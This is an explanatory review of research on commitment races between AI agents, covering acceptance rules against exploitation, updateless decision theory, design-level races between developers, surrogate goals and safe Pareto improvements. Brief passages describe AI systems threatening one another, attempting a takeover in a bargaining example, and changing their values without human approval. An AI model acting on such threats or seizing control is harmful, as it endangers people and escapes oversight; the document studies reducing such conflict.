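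*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives an earlier version without the randomness. Two programs play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An agent that regards 12 each as fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its rival 14, because otherwise rivals that can read its code will offer it nothing else. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for its rival, because the rival still does worse than under the fair deal. This version works only if someone offers such a deal. Randomly accepting or refusing produces a similar result on average even when the only deals available are lopsided, so it better suits a short list of mediators.

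Suppose Alice insists on a mediator that would award her *s* of the 100 units, and gets *c* if there is no agreement. If Bob accepts with probability *a*, Alice expects *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Bob considers 50 a fair share for her, so he wants this to be less than 50. He therefore accepts with a probability just under

(50 − *c*)/(*s* − *c*).

In the acceptance game, *s* is 70 and *c* is 10, so the limit is 40/60, or two thirds. Alice then expects no more than 50. Bob gets 30 with probability two thirds and 10 otherwise, or about 23 on average. The table gives the results for other demands when conflict leaves each agent with 10.

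| Alice's demand | Limit on Bob's acceptance probability | Bob's average under the rule | Bob's payoff if he always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 34 | 40 |
| 70 | 67% | 23.3 | 30 |
| 80 | 57% | 15.7 | 20 |
| 90 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

The limit depends on what Alice would get without an agreement, not on what Bob would get. If the result were a war that left her with −100, Bob could accept a demand for 70 up to 88 percent of the time, because even a 12 percent risk of war would cancel her gain. If she would get 40, he could accept at most a third of the time. If she expects more than 50, perhaps because she has a head start in direct bargaining, the rule can't deter her from demanding more than 50.

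Bob therefore has to know roughly how much conflict would hurt Alice. If he thinks it would leave her with 10 when the true figure is 30, he accepts too often, and she expects about 57 from holding out. This gives her a reason to exaggerate how much conflict would hurt her. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky also warns that the refuser must take the other side's alternatives into account. Refusing a deal does little good if the other side can get the same terms from someone else.

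Alice could also get around the rule by responding to a refusal with a different mediator that would still award her 70. If Bob made a fresh random choice each time, there would be a 96 percent chance that he accepted one of her first three proposals, and she would expect about 68. Bob must instead choose once for the whole dispute and treat every mediator that would give Alice 70 as the same demand. He must also be able to prove that a refusal is final, or the two will renegotiate.

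### Whether it is rational to pay the cost

Once Alice has committed to holding out for 70, following the rule gives Bob almost 7 units less on average than accepting. The argument for following it anyway depends on all the rivals he might have met. As before, *p* is the chance that a rival holds out regardless, and the other rivals hold out only if they gain by it. The rule then gives Bob 50(1 − *p*) + 23.3*p* on average, which is more than the 30 he would get by always accepting whenever *p* is below three quarters. Outright refusal was worthwhile only up to one half, so the rule makes resistance worthwhile against a considerably more stubborn population.

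The philosopher Derek Parfit described a simpler form of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he distinguishes threats from warnings. When I say that I will do something unless you comply, my statement is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. Alice's insistence on her favourite mediator is a threat in this sense, because conflict would leave her with 10. If she could do better by bargaining directly, her refusal to use any other mediator would be a warning.

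Parfit then imagines people who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves, and who are transparent, so they cannot deceive one another. One of them would benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats, because others would believe the threats and give in. The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when doing so is much worse for them. A threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening a threat-ignorer. A threat-ignorer is stricter than an agent using Yudkowsky's rule, and would get 10 against a firm holdout, where that agent would get about 23.

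Parfit doubted that ignoring a threat would itself be rational. In his example, two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up with a bomb. The slave becomes a transparent threat-ignorer, which ends the slavery. One day the bomb's owner forgets this and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The former slave ignores it, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat, because doing so was disastrous for the person who ignored it and better for no one. He argued that the benefits of holding a belief about rationality don't make the belief true.

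Philosophers still disagree about this. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) criticises a close relative of updateless decision theory that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, another AI researcher. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of behaving by how well agents who behave that way do. Schwarz considers a case in which people can see $1 million in a box and can also take an extra $1,000. A predictor who is usually right put the million there only if it predicted that they would leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz says that it is rational to take all the money in sight, even though people disposed to do so usually find only the $1,000. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) discusses a related defence of standard decision theory, which says that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham suggests rejecting that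 defence.

Some of this may be avoidable. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the costly choices as a way of cooperating with one's past self, which makes them look more like keeping a promise than following a strange theory of rational choice. Whether a race occurs depends on how agents behave, not on what that behavior is called. Parfit accepts that transparent people would probably do well to become threat-ignorers. An AI agent that can rewrite its code could make the equivalent change without deciding whether each later refusal is rational.

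The reply has more trouble with timing. Parfit's slave can escape only because the bomb's owner has, "foolishly", not threatened to ignore any change in the slave's dispositions. If the owner had made that threat and meant it, becoming a threat-ignorer would have been fatal. An agent that starts out giving in to threats must therefore change before it meets a threatener who would ignore the change, which puts it back in a race, so the reply works best for agents that were updateless from the beginning.

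### How much depends on the prior

Kokotajlo anticipates this difficulty in *The Commitment Races problem*, writing that going updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once". No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and what other agents' programs will do before it fixes its policy. It therefore still faces the tension between thinking longer and committing sooner when it chooses that policy.

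Soto's essay generalizes the problem. An agent that adapts its behaviour to what it learns can respond well to its situation, but others can exploit this. Ignoring what it learns makes an agent harder to exploit, but it will sometimes respond badly. No rule for choosing between these options is best for every set of beliefs. An updateless agent chooses using its prior, so a different prior would lead it to a different policy.

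Some priors would lead an updateless agent to hold out. Suppose Bob is deciding between following Yudkowsky's rule and insisting on 70 himself. Against rivals that follow the rule, both policies give him about 50. Against rivals that give way to holdouts, insisting gives him 70 rather than 50, a gain of 20. Against firm holdouts, it gives him 10 rather than 23.3, a loss of 13.3. Insisting is therefore better if he expects to meet more than two rivals that give way for every three firm holdouts. (This ignores his small loss against rivals that follow the rule, which could change the result if they were very common.) An updateless Bob with such a prior would hold out, even after learning that Alice was holding out too.

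This makes it hard to dismiss holdouts as foolish. An agent with reasonable beliefs may adopt a policy with good expected results and still end up in a ruinous conflict because of it. Kokotajlo similarly argues that aggressive commitments are more tempting the more confident agents are that others will give way rather than resist exploitation. He is fairly optimistic that AI agents will tend to resist, partly because they may have learned to do so from human culture or from their own histories.

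Soto is less optimistic that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a system becomes more capable, it can beat a human at Go more easily, because the human doesn't improve, but beating a copy of itself does not get easier. Soto thinks avoiding wasteful conflict may be more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. Intelligence would then help only if the ability to cooperate grew faster than the ability to take more.

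### Whether learning about others can do harm

Another defence of the reply is that agents race to commit only if learning what others have done first would leave them worse off. It would for an agent that gives way to holdouts. But if Bob uses Yudkowsky's rule, he accepts the other agent's mediator with the same probability whether he learns of that agent's commitment early or late. Learning of it early does not leave him worse off, so he has no reason to hurry.

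This seems right about an agent that already has a good policy. But Bob must still choose that policy, which is where Soto sees the danger. Bob may choose badly if he ignores what he knows about Alice, but if he uses all of it to decide how far her commitments should influence him, she may already be influencing him. So even if races arise only where information does harm, updateless agents may still race, because they may want to settle their policies before learning too much.

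A commenter on Soto's essay proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe, arguing that this would never discourage an agent from thinking clearly. Bob would ignore the news that Alice had committed, but could think for as long as he liked about what agents like her would do.

Soto objected that it is philosophically difficult to draw a sharp line between calculation and observation, and that agents might draw it in different places. Soto's more serious objection was that some agents might not give up the chance to exploit what others work out by thinking. If Bob can calculate that Alice will hold out, and changes his policy to fit, she can exploit his reasoning just as she could have exploited his observations. The commenter was willing to accept some losses of this kind in exchange for a simpler theory. That may be a sensible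 trade if such exploitation is rare, but it would be especially likely in a race over acceptance rules between agents that can read each other's code.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Sometimes a prior is bad because the agent has never thought of an important possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider what an updateless agent should do when it discovers one. In their version of Chicken, the other driver predicts Alice's policy, then moves first, choosing the best response to it. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves when the other driver dares, and −10 if they crash.

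If Alice's policy is to dare whatever she sees, a driver who predicts this will swerve. But suppose some drivers are "crazy" and always dare. If the probability of meeting one is p, Alice's expected loss from always daring is 10p. If her policy is instead to swerve whenever the other driver dares, she loses 1 for certain, because the predicting drivers will dare too. She should therefore choose to swerve only if p is greater than 1/10.

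Suppose that crazy drivers have never occurred to Alice. She adopts a policy of daring, sees the other driver dare, and only then realises that some drivers might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this and sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, and follows the policy that would have been best given that prior. With a revised prior of 5 percent she still dares, and with 20 percent she swerves. Unlike an ordinary agent, she does not treat the other driver's daring as evidence that this driver is crazy.

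Open-mindedness would make early commitment less dangerous. An agent could bind itself to treat holdouts the way it would have planned to if it had understood more, and then keep thinking. This could be especially useful with AI mediators, since nobody can list every mediator that someone might build. Abram Demski also defends this approach in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024).

But it can also let others exploit the agent. A driver who isn't crazy might dare just to make Alice think of crazy drivers, knowing that she will then swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always avoid such exploitation while following the policy that is best by its revised prior. They consider a version that reverts to the old plan whenever changing it would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer the version that sometimes lets others exploit the agent.

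Kokotajlo objected that this brings back the race, because agents could commit to outlandish strategies so that others who became aware of them would revise their priors and conform. A defender of the proposal replied that Alice swerves only because she would have wanted to if she had known about crazy drivers from the start, so her rivals can gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo was not satisfied, since a victim who gives in to ordinary threats could say much the same. But he found it plausible that an open-minded agent would at least do better than a naive consequentialist.

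Who is right depends largely on how an agent sets its revised prior. If it bases the prior on how often agents would actually come to hold out no matter what, one rival's stunt may barely change its policy. If Alice instead gives every newly discovered type of rival equal weight, she assigns crazy drivers a probability of one half and swerves. Macé and colleagues mention both approaches and call the second unrealistic, but their proposal doesn't include a theory of how to set priors.

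### The missing general theory

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubts that it solves commitment races. In a reply to Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, Dai reported thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and said others seemed stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that reasoning into even an informal decision theory.

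The Ultimatum game leaves out much of what makes the general problem difficult. It has two players, known payoffs and an obvious fair split, and the responder knows exactly what the proposer is demanding. A general theory would have to specify what counts as a demand, what the fair alternative is, and how one agent's policy affects another's when each tries to predict the other. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists several unsolved problems of this sort, including how to define what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output than it does, and considers most of them wide open.

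*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) makes some progress on a formal version. It generalises Yudkowsky's 2013 idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The procedure keeps only outcomes in every player's set, and picks one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. If the fair sets meet a certain continuity condition, such an outcome always exists. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player objects only to getting less than the other, the procedure leads both to cooperate.

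But the procedure takes the fair sets as given and doesn't always settle on a single result. In another example, one player objects to getting less than the other, while the second accepts any outcome in which it cooperates. The procedure then permits everything from full cooperation to complete exploitation of the second player, and has to choose arbitrarily. It also assumes the players have a kind of access to each other's actions that agents in a race may not have until after they commit.

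Yudkowsky accepted that he doesn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need. Dai thinks the solution may be entirely different. Agents may try to win races by making the best commitments they can as quickly as possible, or there may be a messy mixture of racing and cooperation.

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He is less sure that people will build such agents. An AI developer who asked experts today for a theory of rational choice would probably get causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or standard game theory, all of which recommend making the best of commitments others have already made.

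## The reply that agents can be designed not to race

Kokotajlo's argument in *The Commitment Races problem* concerns narrow consequentialists, which don't care how their present options came about. Many possible agents do care, such as a person who refuses on principle to pay a blackmailer, and developers could give AI agents a similar trait. If only narrow consequentialists race, developers could prevent races over mediators by building other kinds of agents.

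Developers could proceed without a finished decision theory. Kokotajlo suspects that no simple theory does well among many different agents that can make binding commitments and learn about one another, and that perhaps even most humans would outperform the best such theory. He would therefore consider algorithms that nobody would call a decision theory. His example is an unusually wise and virtuous person in a secure simulated environment, with any tools they want. That person could still calculate what an updateless agent would do, and do the same when it seemed sensible.

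### Why Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic

In later comments, Kokotajlo says he expects AI agents to handle commitments better than people do, partly because aggressive commitments benefit an agent only if enough other agents give way. He still treats the problem as one of his main priorities.

Developers wouldn't have to change every agent to make holding out a worse strategy than not holding out. In the acceptance game, holdouts insist on a mediator that would award them 70 of 100 units. Suppose some agents are resistant, meaning they accept only the even-handed mediator, and the rest accept any mediator. A holdout gets 70 units against an agent that accepts any mediator and 10 against a resistant one, while an agent that doesn't hold out gets 50 against either. Holding out therefore yields less on average once more than a third of agents are resistant.

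Each developer might prefer that others build the resistant third of agents, because a resistant agent gets 10 against any remaining holdout and a pliable one gets 30. This changes if holdouts can tell which agents are resistant and don't hold out against them, because resistant agents then get 50 while pliable ones still get 30.

Kokotajlo also argues that agents that understand commitment races have a reason to stop being narrow consequentialists, and that few agents will be narrow consequentialists to begin with unless someone builds them that way. Agents can also learn from human history. In some cultures people could bind themselves by oath, and lost status if they broke it. People with conflicting interests also developed ideas of fairness that let them cooperate without rewarding bullies, and the historical record gives some indication of which ideas worked.

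### A rule against being exploited

Kokotajlo's most specific design starts with an agent that maximises expected utility and adds a nearly absolute rule against being exploited. The agent applies a classifier to every course of action it imagines and avoids any that the classifier marks strongly enough as exploitation. Assigning exploitation a huge negative utility might have the same effect.

If Alice insisted on her favourite mediator, this agent would consider why she was insisting as well as the 30 units it would get. It would refuse if she was insisting only because she expected it to give way. It would accept the even-handed mediator, and perhaps a 70–30 split in her favour if she had contributed more to what they were dividing.

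The classifier could make mistakes. Alice might find a mediator that applies a neutral rule but overestimates what she would get from conflict, and the classifier might not flag this. Kokotajlo thinks that an agent facing a much more intelligent rival, or one that can simulate it in detail, is probably in trouble anyway. He would also have the classifier treat any search for terms that would evade it as exploitation. A more advanced version could use moral reasoning to revise its concept of exploitation, while applying the classifier to that reasoning.

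One critic, who works on safe Pareto improvements, objected that the rule works only if would-be exploiters adapt to it, and that they might instead adopt a rule against compromise for the same reason. Kokotajlo replied that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, so an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, though it can still be hurt. The critic thought this was true but trivial, because the hard part is avoiding exploitation without giving up too much. Kokotajlo accepted that if enough rivals were already committed to being nasty, resisting could leave an agent worse off than giving in, though both expect such rivals to be rare.

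Well-meaning agents could also clash if their classifiers classified the same case differently. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post knew of groups of people who had tried hard to be rational but ended up permanently punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

### Studying principles before rivals

Kokotajlo also suggests that an agent put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to. It would first study bargaining in general until it found and adopted a strategy with good properties.

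DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why looking at a rival too soon can leave an agent worse off. Suppose Alice registers her program on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before choosing his own. Alice can make her program demand more if Bob looks, because someone who looks first probably intends to adapt. Bob can avoid this by not looking, but then he may choose a program incompatible with hers.

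An agent that followed Kokotajlo's advice would decide what makes a mediator acceptable before finding out which mediators its rivals had insisted on. Ideally, it would also decide before knowing which bargaining solution favoured it, so that it couldn't choose a principle just to gain the extra units. But a dispute might arise before it had decided, and Alice could announce her commitment whether or not Bob wanted to hear it. It is also hard to study bargaining in general without thinking about what rivals would do.

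### Openness to reasons and impartiality

Clifton's deliberation module would let an agent depart from its usual protocol when the other side gave good reasons. Kokotajlo added that the module must be neither a coward nor a bully, and that it should reason about universal principles and natural points of agreement rather than which choice has the best expected outcome.

Suppose Bob's agent normally accepts only mediators that use the Nash solution, and Alice proposes one that uses Kalai-Smorodinsky. The module could accept an argument that Kalai-Smorodinsky suits this dispute better, but it should not give in just because Alice has already bound herself. DiGiovanni points out that if Bob's program lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's, she has a reason to demand more from it. Clifton admitted that it wasn't clear how to build a module that could distinguish a good argument from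 a prior commitment.

DiGiovanni's example, writing norms of impartiality into an auditable specification, is simpler. An agent could ask whether it would still accept a mediator if the two sides swapped places. An agent using this test in the acceptance game would reject both lopsided mediators, including the one that would award it 70. A rule against being exploited is weaker because it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting the other side.

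Developers already publish documents of this kind. The institute LawAI reports that OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so that people can understand and discuss the choices in it. Rivals can learn from a published norm what a developer intended, but to rely on it in a bargain, they would also have to verify that training produced an agent that follows it and that the developer couldn't secretly change it.

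### Rewarding rivals that cooperate

A commenter on Soto's essay about updatelessness proposed a decision procedure that rewards a rival for visibly playing its part in a fair joint policy. The agent first tries to agree with its rival on the joint policy that is best for both together, which works only if they have compatible ideas of what is best. If that fails, the agent does as well for itself as it can while capping the rival's expected payoff at slightly less than the rival would have got under the joint policy.

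Suppose Bob holds out for a mediator that would give him 70, and Alice's agent thinks the fair joint policy is to use the even-handed mediator. With a penalty of 2 units, the agent would limit Bob's expected payoff to 48. If it accepts his mediator with probability *a*, he expects 70*a* + 10(1 − *a*), so *a* must be about 63 percent. Alice then averages 22.7 units, slightly less than under Yudkowsky's rule of accepting just rarely enough to make holding out unprofitable, but Bob has a definite reason to switch to the even-handed mediator.

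The commenter treats the choice of decision procedure as a strategic move. If Alice's agent always gives way once it learns that Bob's won't, Bob does best to build an agent that never gives way and to make this obvious. If her agent gives the best deals to rivals that visibly cooperate, he does best to build one that does so.

Soto replied that Bob could do the same thing one level up, by punishing Alice for any idea of fairness too far from his own. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents' procedures will be similar enough for them to coordinate automatically. Two agents with the same decision theory can still model a dispute differently or notice different evidence about each other.

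### How the race passes to designers

A developer who expects other agents to accept any reasonable mediator can gain by building an agent that holds out for the mediator it prefers. Choosing a design is itself a commitment, and developers usually make it before their agents have met any others. The meta-level race could therefore take place between companies, whose strategic choices DiGiovanni's model of bargaining leaves out.

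In Madmon and Tennenholtz's model of this stage, each stakeholder chooses an agent, including its model, prompts, tools and training. Stakeholder *i*'s payoff, *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), depends on every agent chosen.

In the example of contract bargaining, Player 1 chooses an expensive or a cheap model for its agent. Player 2 makes the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each player's payoff is its share of the surplus the agents produce together, minus the cost of its own agent. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

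| | Player 1: expensive | Player 1: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2: expensive** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Player 2: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Player 2: expensive with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Player 2: cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Player 1 does better with the cheap model whatever Player 2 chooses, and Player 2 always does best with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, although both would get more with expensive models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23). Neither gains by choosing first, so the game is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to a race. It shows that developers can each choose sensibly and still produce a bad combination of agents.

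When both players use cheap models, the tool lowers their combined payoff. It adds 0.24 to a surplus of 10 but costs Player 2 0.91. It also shifts about 8 percent of the surplus from Player 1 to Player 2, so Player 2 gains 0.05 overall and Player 1 loses 0.72.

If a platform bans the tool, both players still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but Player 2 is slightly worse off and would veto the ban if both players had to consent. Player 1 could easily compensate Player 2. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can leave someone worse off and suggest that designers could require every party to gain.

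Their other example has the same form as choosing a mediator. Two stakeholders must choose a format for their agents' negotiation. Player 1 has a powerful model and prefers free-form language, while Player 2 has a weaker one and prefers a structured protocol. If they choose different formats, both lose.

| | Language | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

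The same payoffs could describe two developers who each build an agent that works with only one mediator. Going first does help here. If Player 1 publicly releases an agent that handles only free-form language, Player 2 gets 3 by adopting language too and −2 otherwise, so it adopts language. If they choose without seeing each other's decisions, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its favourite format with probability 7/12. The formats then fail to match slightly more than half the time, and each player averages 0.92, much less than the 3 it would get if both used the other's favourite.

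Madmon and Tennenholtz offer two solutions. In the first, a mediator promises 8 units to either player if that player alone chooses language. Language is then each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. But a similar promise could lead both to choose the structured protocol instead, so the players have a reason to fight over who writes the promise. In the second, the mediator tosses a coin and recommends the same format to both, which gives each player 4 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it. But the coin toss would not change the choice of a developer that had already bound itself to one format.

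### Mediation with real bargaining data

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a design game from a dataset of bargaining between language models. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them by alternating offers, with Alice's model going first. Their payoffs are the models' average results across many settings. Without mediation, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a total payoff of about 0.073.

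Restricting both to Google's Gemini models raised the total by about 11 percent, but only when the platform also excluded the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stayed available, there was another equilibrium in which both chose it and did worse than with no restriction. A mediator that recommended pairs of models and paid small vouchers for following the recommendation raised the total by about 30 percent, or about 20 percent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

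These results suggest that influencing which agents people deploy can be worthwhile even if nobody changes how the agents bargain. They are weaker evidence about races, because the stakeholders chose from a fixed set of models that developers have since replaced, and no stakeholder could build an agent to hold out for a particular mediator. Madmon and Tennenholtz also assume that the platform can impose its restrictions or fund its vouchers, but two rival AI companies might not accept such a platform.

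### Whether developers would do better than their agents

Developers have some advantages over the agents they build. Only a few companies can build the most capable models, and governments, journalists and rivals watch them closely. Developers can also meet, sign contracts and change their plans before they release anything, whereas two agents that have already rewritten themselves may no longer be able to.

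Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that another reason for optimism is that developers know less than their agents will. An advanced agent may be able to predict exactly which bargaining solution favours it. A developer today probably can't, but can still see that conflict would be terrible. Suppose neither developer in the format game knows which format will favour it. Each then expects 4 from agreeing on either format and −2 from a mismatch. Neither has a reason to prefer one format over the other, so talking should be enough to reach an agreement.

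This makes an early agreement valuable. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties share uncertainty, so they lose the opportunity if they all reflect first. Developers may therefore need to agree on a mediator, or on a way of choosing one, before they know whom it will favour. Torges suggests they could coordinate on how they train their agents, or build one joint system. An outside company might also supply a bargaining module that everyone adopts because it works well.

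Competition makes this harder. Torges compares a close race between developers to a game in which both players move at once, because each may lock in a design before seeing the other's. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choice, but the leader might then become powerful enough not to need to bargain. Releasing several versions lets developers correct a mismatch, but it also gives each a reason to tolerate one for a while in the hope that the other will change first.

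Evidence from people who use agents is mixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, possibly because they had to decide in advance and couldn't react emotionally. But it also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and cheating. Neither finding is much evidence of how companies would behave with large sums at stake.

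Developers could also create incompatible agents by accident. Torges notes that an agent's expectations about others may depend on the random starting point of its training or on the rivals it happened to train against. Humans also differ in what they offer in the Ultimatum game. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Agents from different companies could likewise learn different standards without anyone choosing them.

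A sensible precaution can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal meant to draw threats away from what it really cares about. The developers could have avoided this by allowing that one kind of change when the AI couldn't consult anyone. Kokotajlo once tried to commit too soon himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad he hadn't been able to bind himself.

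### Leaving the problem to later AIs

If developers can't be sure of getting this right, they might leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs. Kokotajlo thinks developers can do this to some extent, and that those AIs could also put off the decision until they understand it better.

Dai doubted that AIs would be good at this if they learned from humans or deferred to them. People often give in to threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that human society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. If AI agents were only as competent as humans, he would expect some squabbling and perhaps a few fights, followed by shared norms and a stable government. Dai thought exploitation could become much worse than it is now, because an exploiter could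 demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agreed that deferring to humans was one of the likelier routes to a terrible conflict. Another was that humans would build naive consequentialists, knowingly or not.

DiGiovanni thinks people can safely leave some of the problem to later AIs, but not all of it. An AI that is excellent at other tasks may still be bad at commitment races, which are subtle and unlike most of what it has encountered. AIs also may not converge on one correct decision theory before they face high-stakes decisions. Developers could at least instruct AIs to be cautious about such decisions when no human is available to consult, but any humans they do consult would need to understand the problem well enough to give useful advice.

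Some of the work also takes time. Agents need ways to make cooperative commitments credible before they meet, and an AI that does what its developer wants won't automatically have them. People may also lock a bad decision into early AIs before any wiser AI exists to object. DiGiovanni's example is training an AI to bargain fairly and taking no other precautions.

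## The view that races should be made less costly

However well people design agents, the agents may never agree on which mediator is fair. Some researchers therefore look for ways agents could agree on what happens after their commitments clash. In the acceptance game, two agents that both hold out for 70 of the 100 units get 10 each. Both would prefer a conflict that left them with 30 each, so they could agree to make their conflict less wasteful while each still insisted on its own mediator.

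### Changes that leave nobody worse off

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies players who each send a representative to play a game for them. The players trust the representatives to play well but can't predict how the representatives will play. Before the game, the players can jointly change their instructions by ruling out some moves and telling the representatives to value outcomes differently. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

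Players can accept a change that raises both their payoffs in every case, even if they disagree about how the original game would have gone. Such disagreement can rule out other changes. If two drivers in a game of Chicken each expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who goes straight, because each expects to do better without it.

One way to make such a change is a token game, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) introduce in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. The players first commit to what they will do after each pair of announcements, then announce moves instead of making them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

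| Outcome | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. This makes no outcome worse for either driver and leaves their incentives unchanged. In the mixed equilibrium of both games, for example, each driver goes straight one time in six. The extra value comes from a third move that the second driver would never choose alone, because it gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome, so the drivers commit to using the move and sharing the proceeds. If the first driver announces "straight" and the second "swerve", the second makes this move and the first pays them 3.

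Surrogate goals are an older idea of the same kind. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017. Suppose Bob might threaten to destroy something Alice values unless she accepts his mediator. Alice gives her agent an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from writing down a particular meaningless number. Her agent gives in to threats against this goal as often as it gives in to threats of destruction. If Bob would slightly rather write down the number than destroy something, he will threaten that instead. His threats work as well as before, but if one fails and he carries it out, he damages nothing that Alice originally cared about.

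*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes four ways to give language models such a goal. Fine-tuning (further training) and a three-step procedure built around the model worked about equally well at making the models treat both kinds of threat alike.

### Keeping the demand and changing the conflict

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose that agents use renegotiation programs. Each agent submits a program that can read the other's code. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the agent would have submitted anyway, and a rule for proposing a better outcome if the defaults clash. It runs in four steps:

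1. Check whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if the two default programs met.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, apply both agents' rules to it. If the rules return the same improvement, carry it out.
4. If they return different improvements, do what the defaults would have done.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share no matter what. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. The demands are incompatible, so by default the device goes off. If both AIs use renegotiation programs, they still make these demands, but each then proposes that they both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device.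 Since the proposals match, they fight in this less destructive way.

An agent has less reason to reject a renegotiation program than to reject a mediator. A mediator chooses the split, so an agent can gain by refusing one that would award it too little. A renegotiation program doesn't change the demands, and it replaces an outcome only if both sides prefer the replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well by putting its default inside a renegotiation program, if it believes the other side won't punish it for doing so. Even an agent that has committed to refusing every mediator could use a renegotiation program, because no third party decides anything.

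### Agreeing on an improvement

The regress could return here, because the two sides may prefer different improvements. Suppose Alice and Bob are both holding out and would get 10 each. Alice's program proposes a split of 60 to 40 in her favour, and Bob's proposes the reverse. The proposals don't match, so both still get 10. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable improvements instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

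In the acceptance game, Alice can include every outcome in which Bob gets exactly 30 and she gets at least 30. Bob could get 30 by accepting her favourite mediator, so these outcomes don't reward him for refusing it. Bob likewise includes every outcome in which Alice gets exactly 30 and he gets at least 30. The two sets share one outcome, in which each gets 30. This still wastes 40 units, but each does 20 better than in the original conflict. Alice can also keep her more ambitious proposals in her set in case Bob is willing to accept one.

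Each program must be able to adjust its set to the other's. Otherwise, adding a modest outcome might save Alice from conflict with a stubborn Bob but make her miss a better deal with a more generous one, if the selection rule picked the modest outcome.

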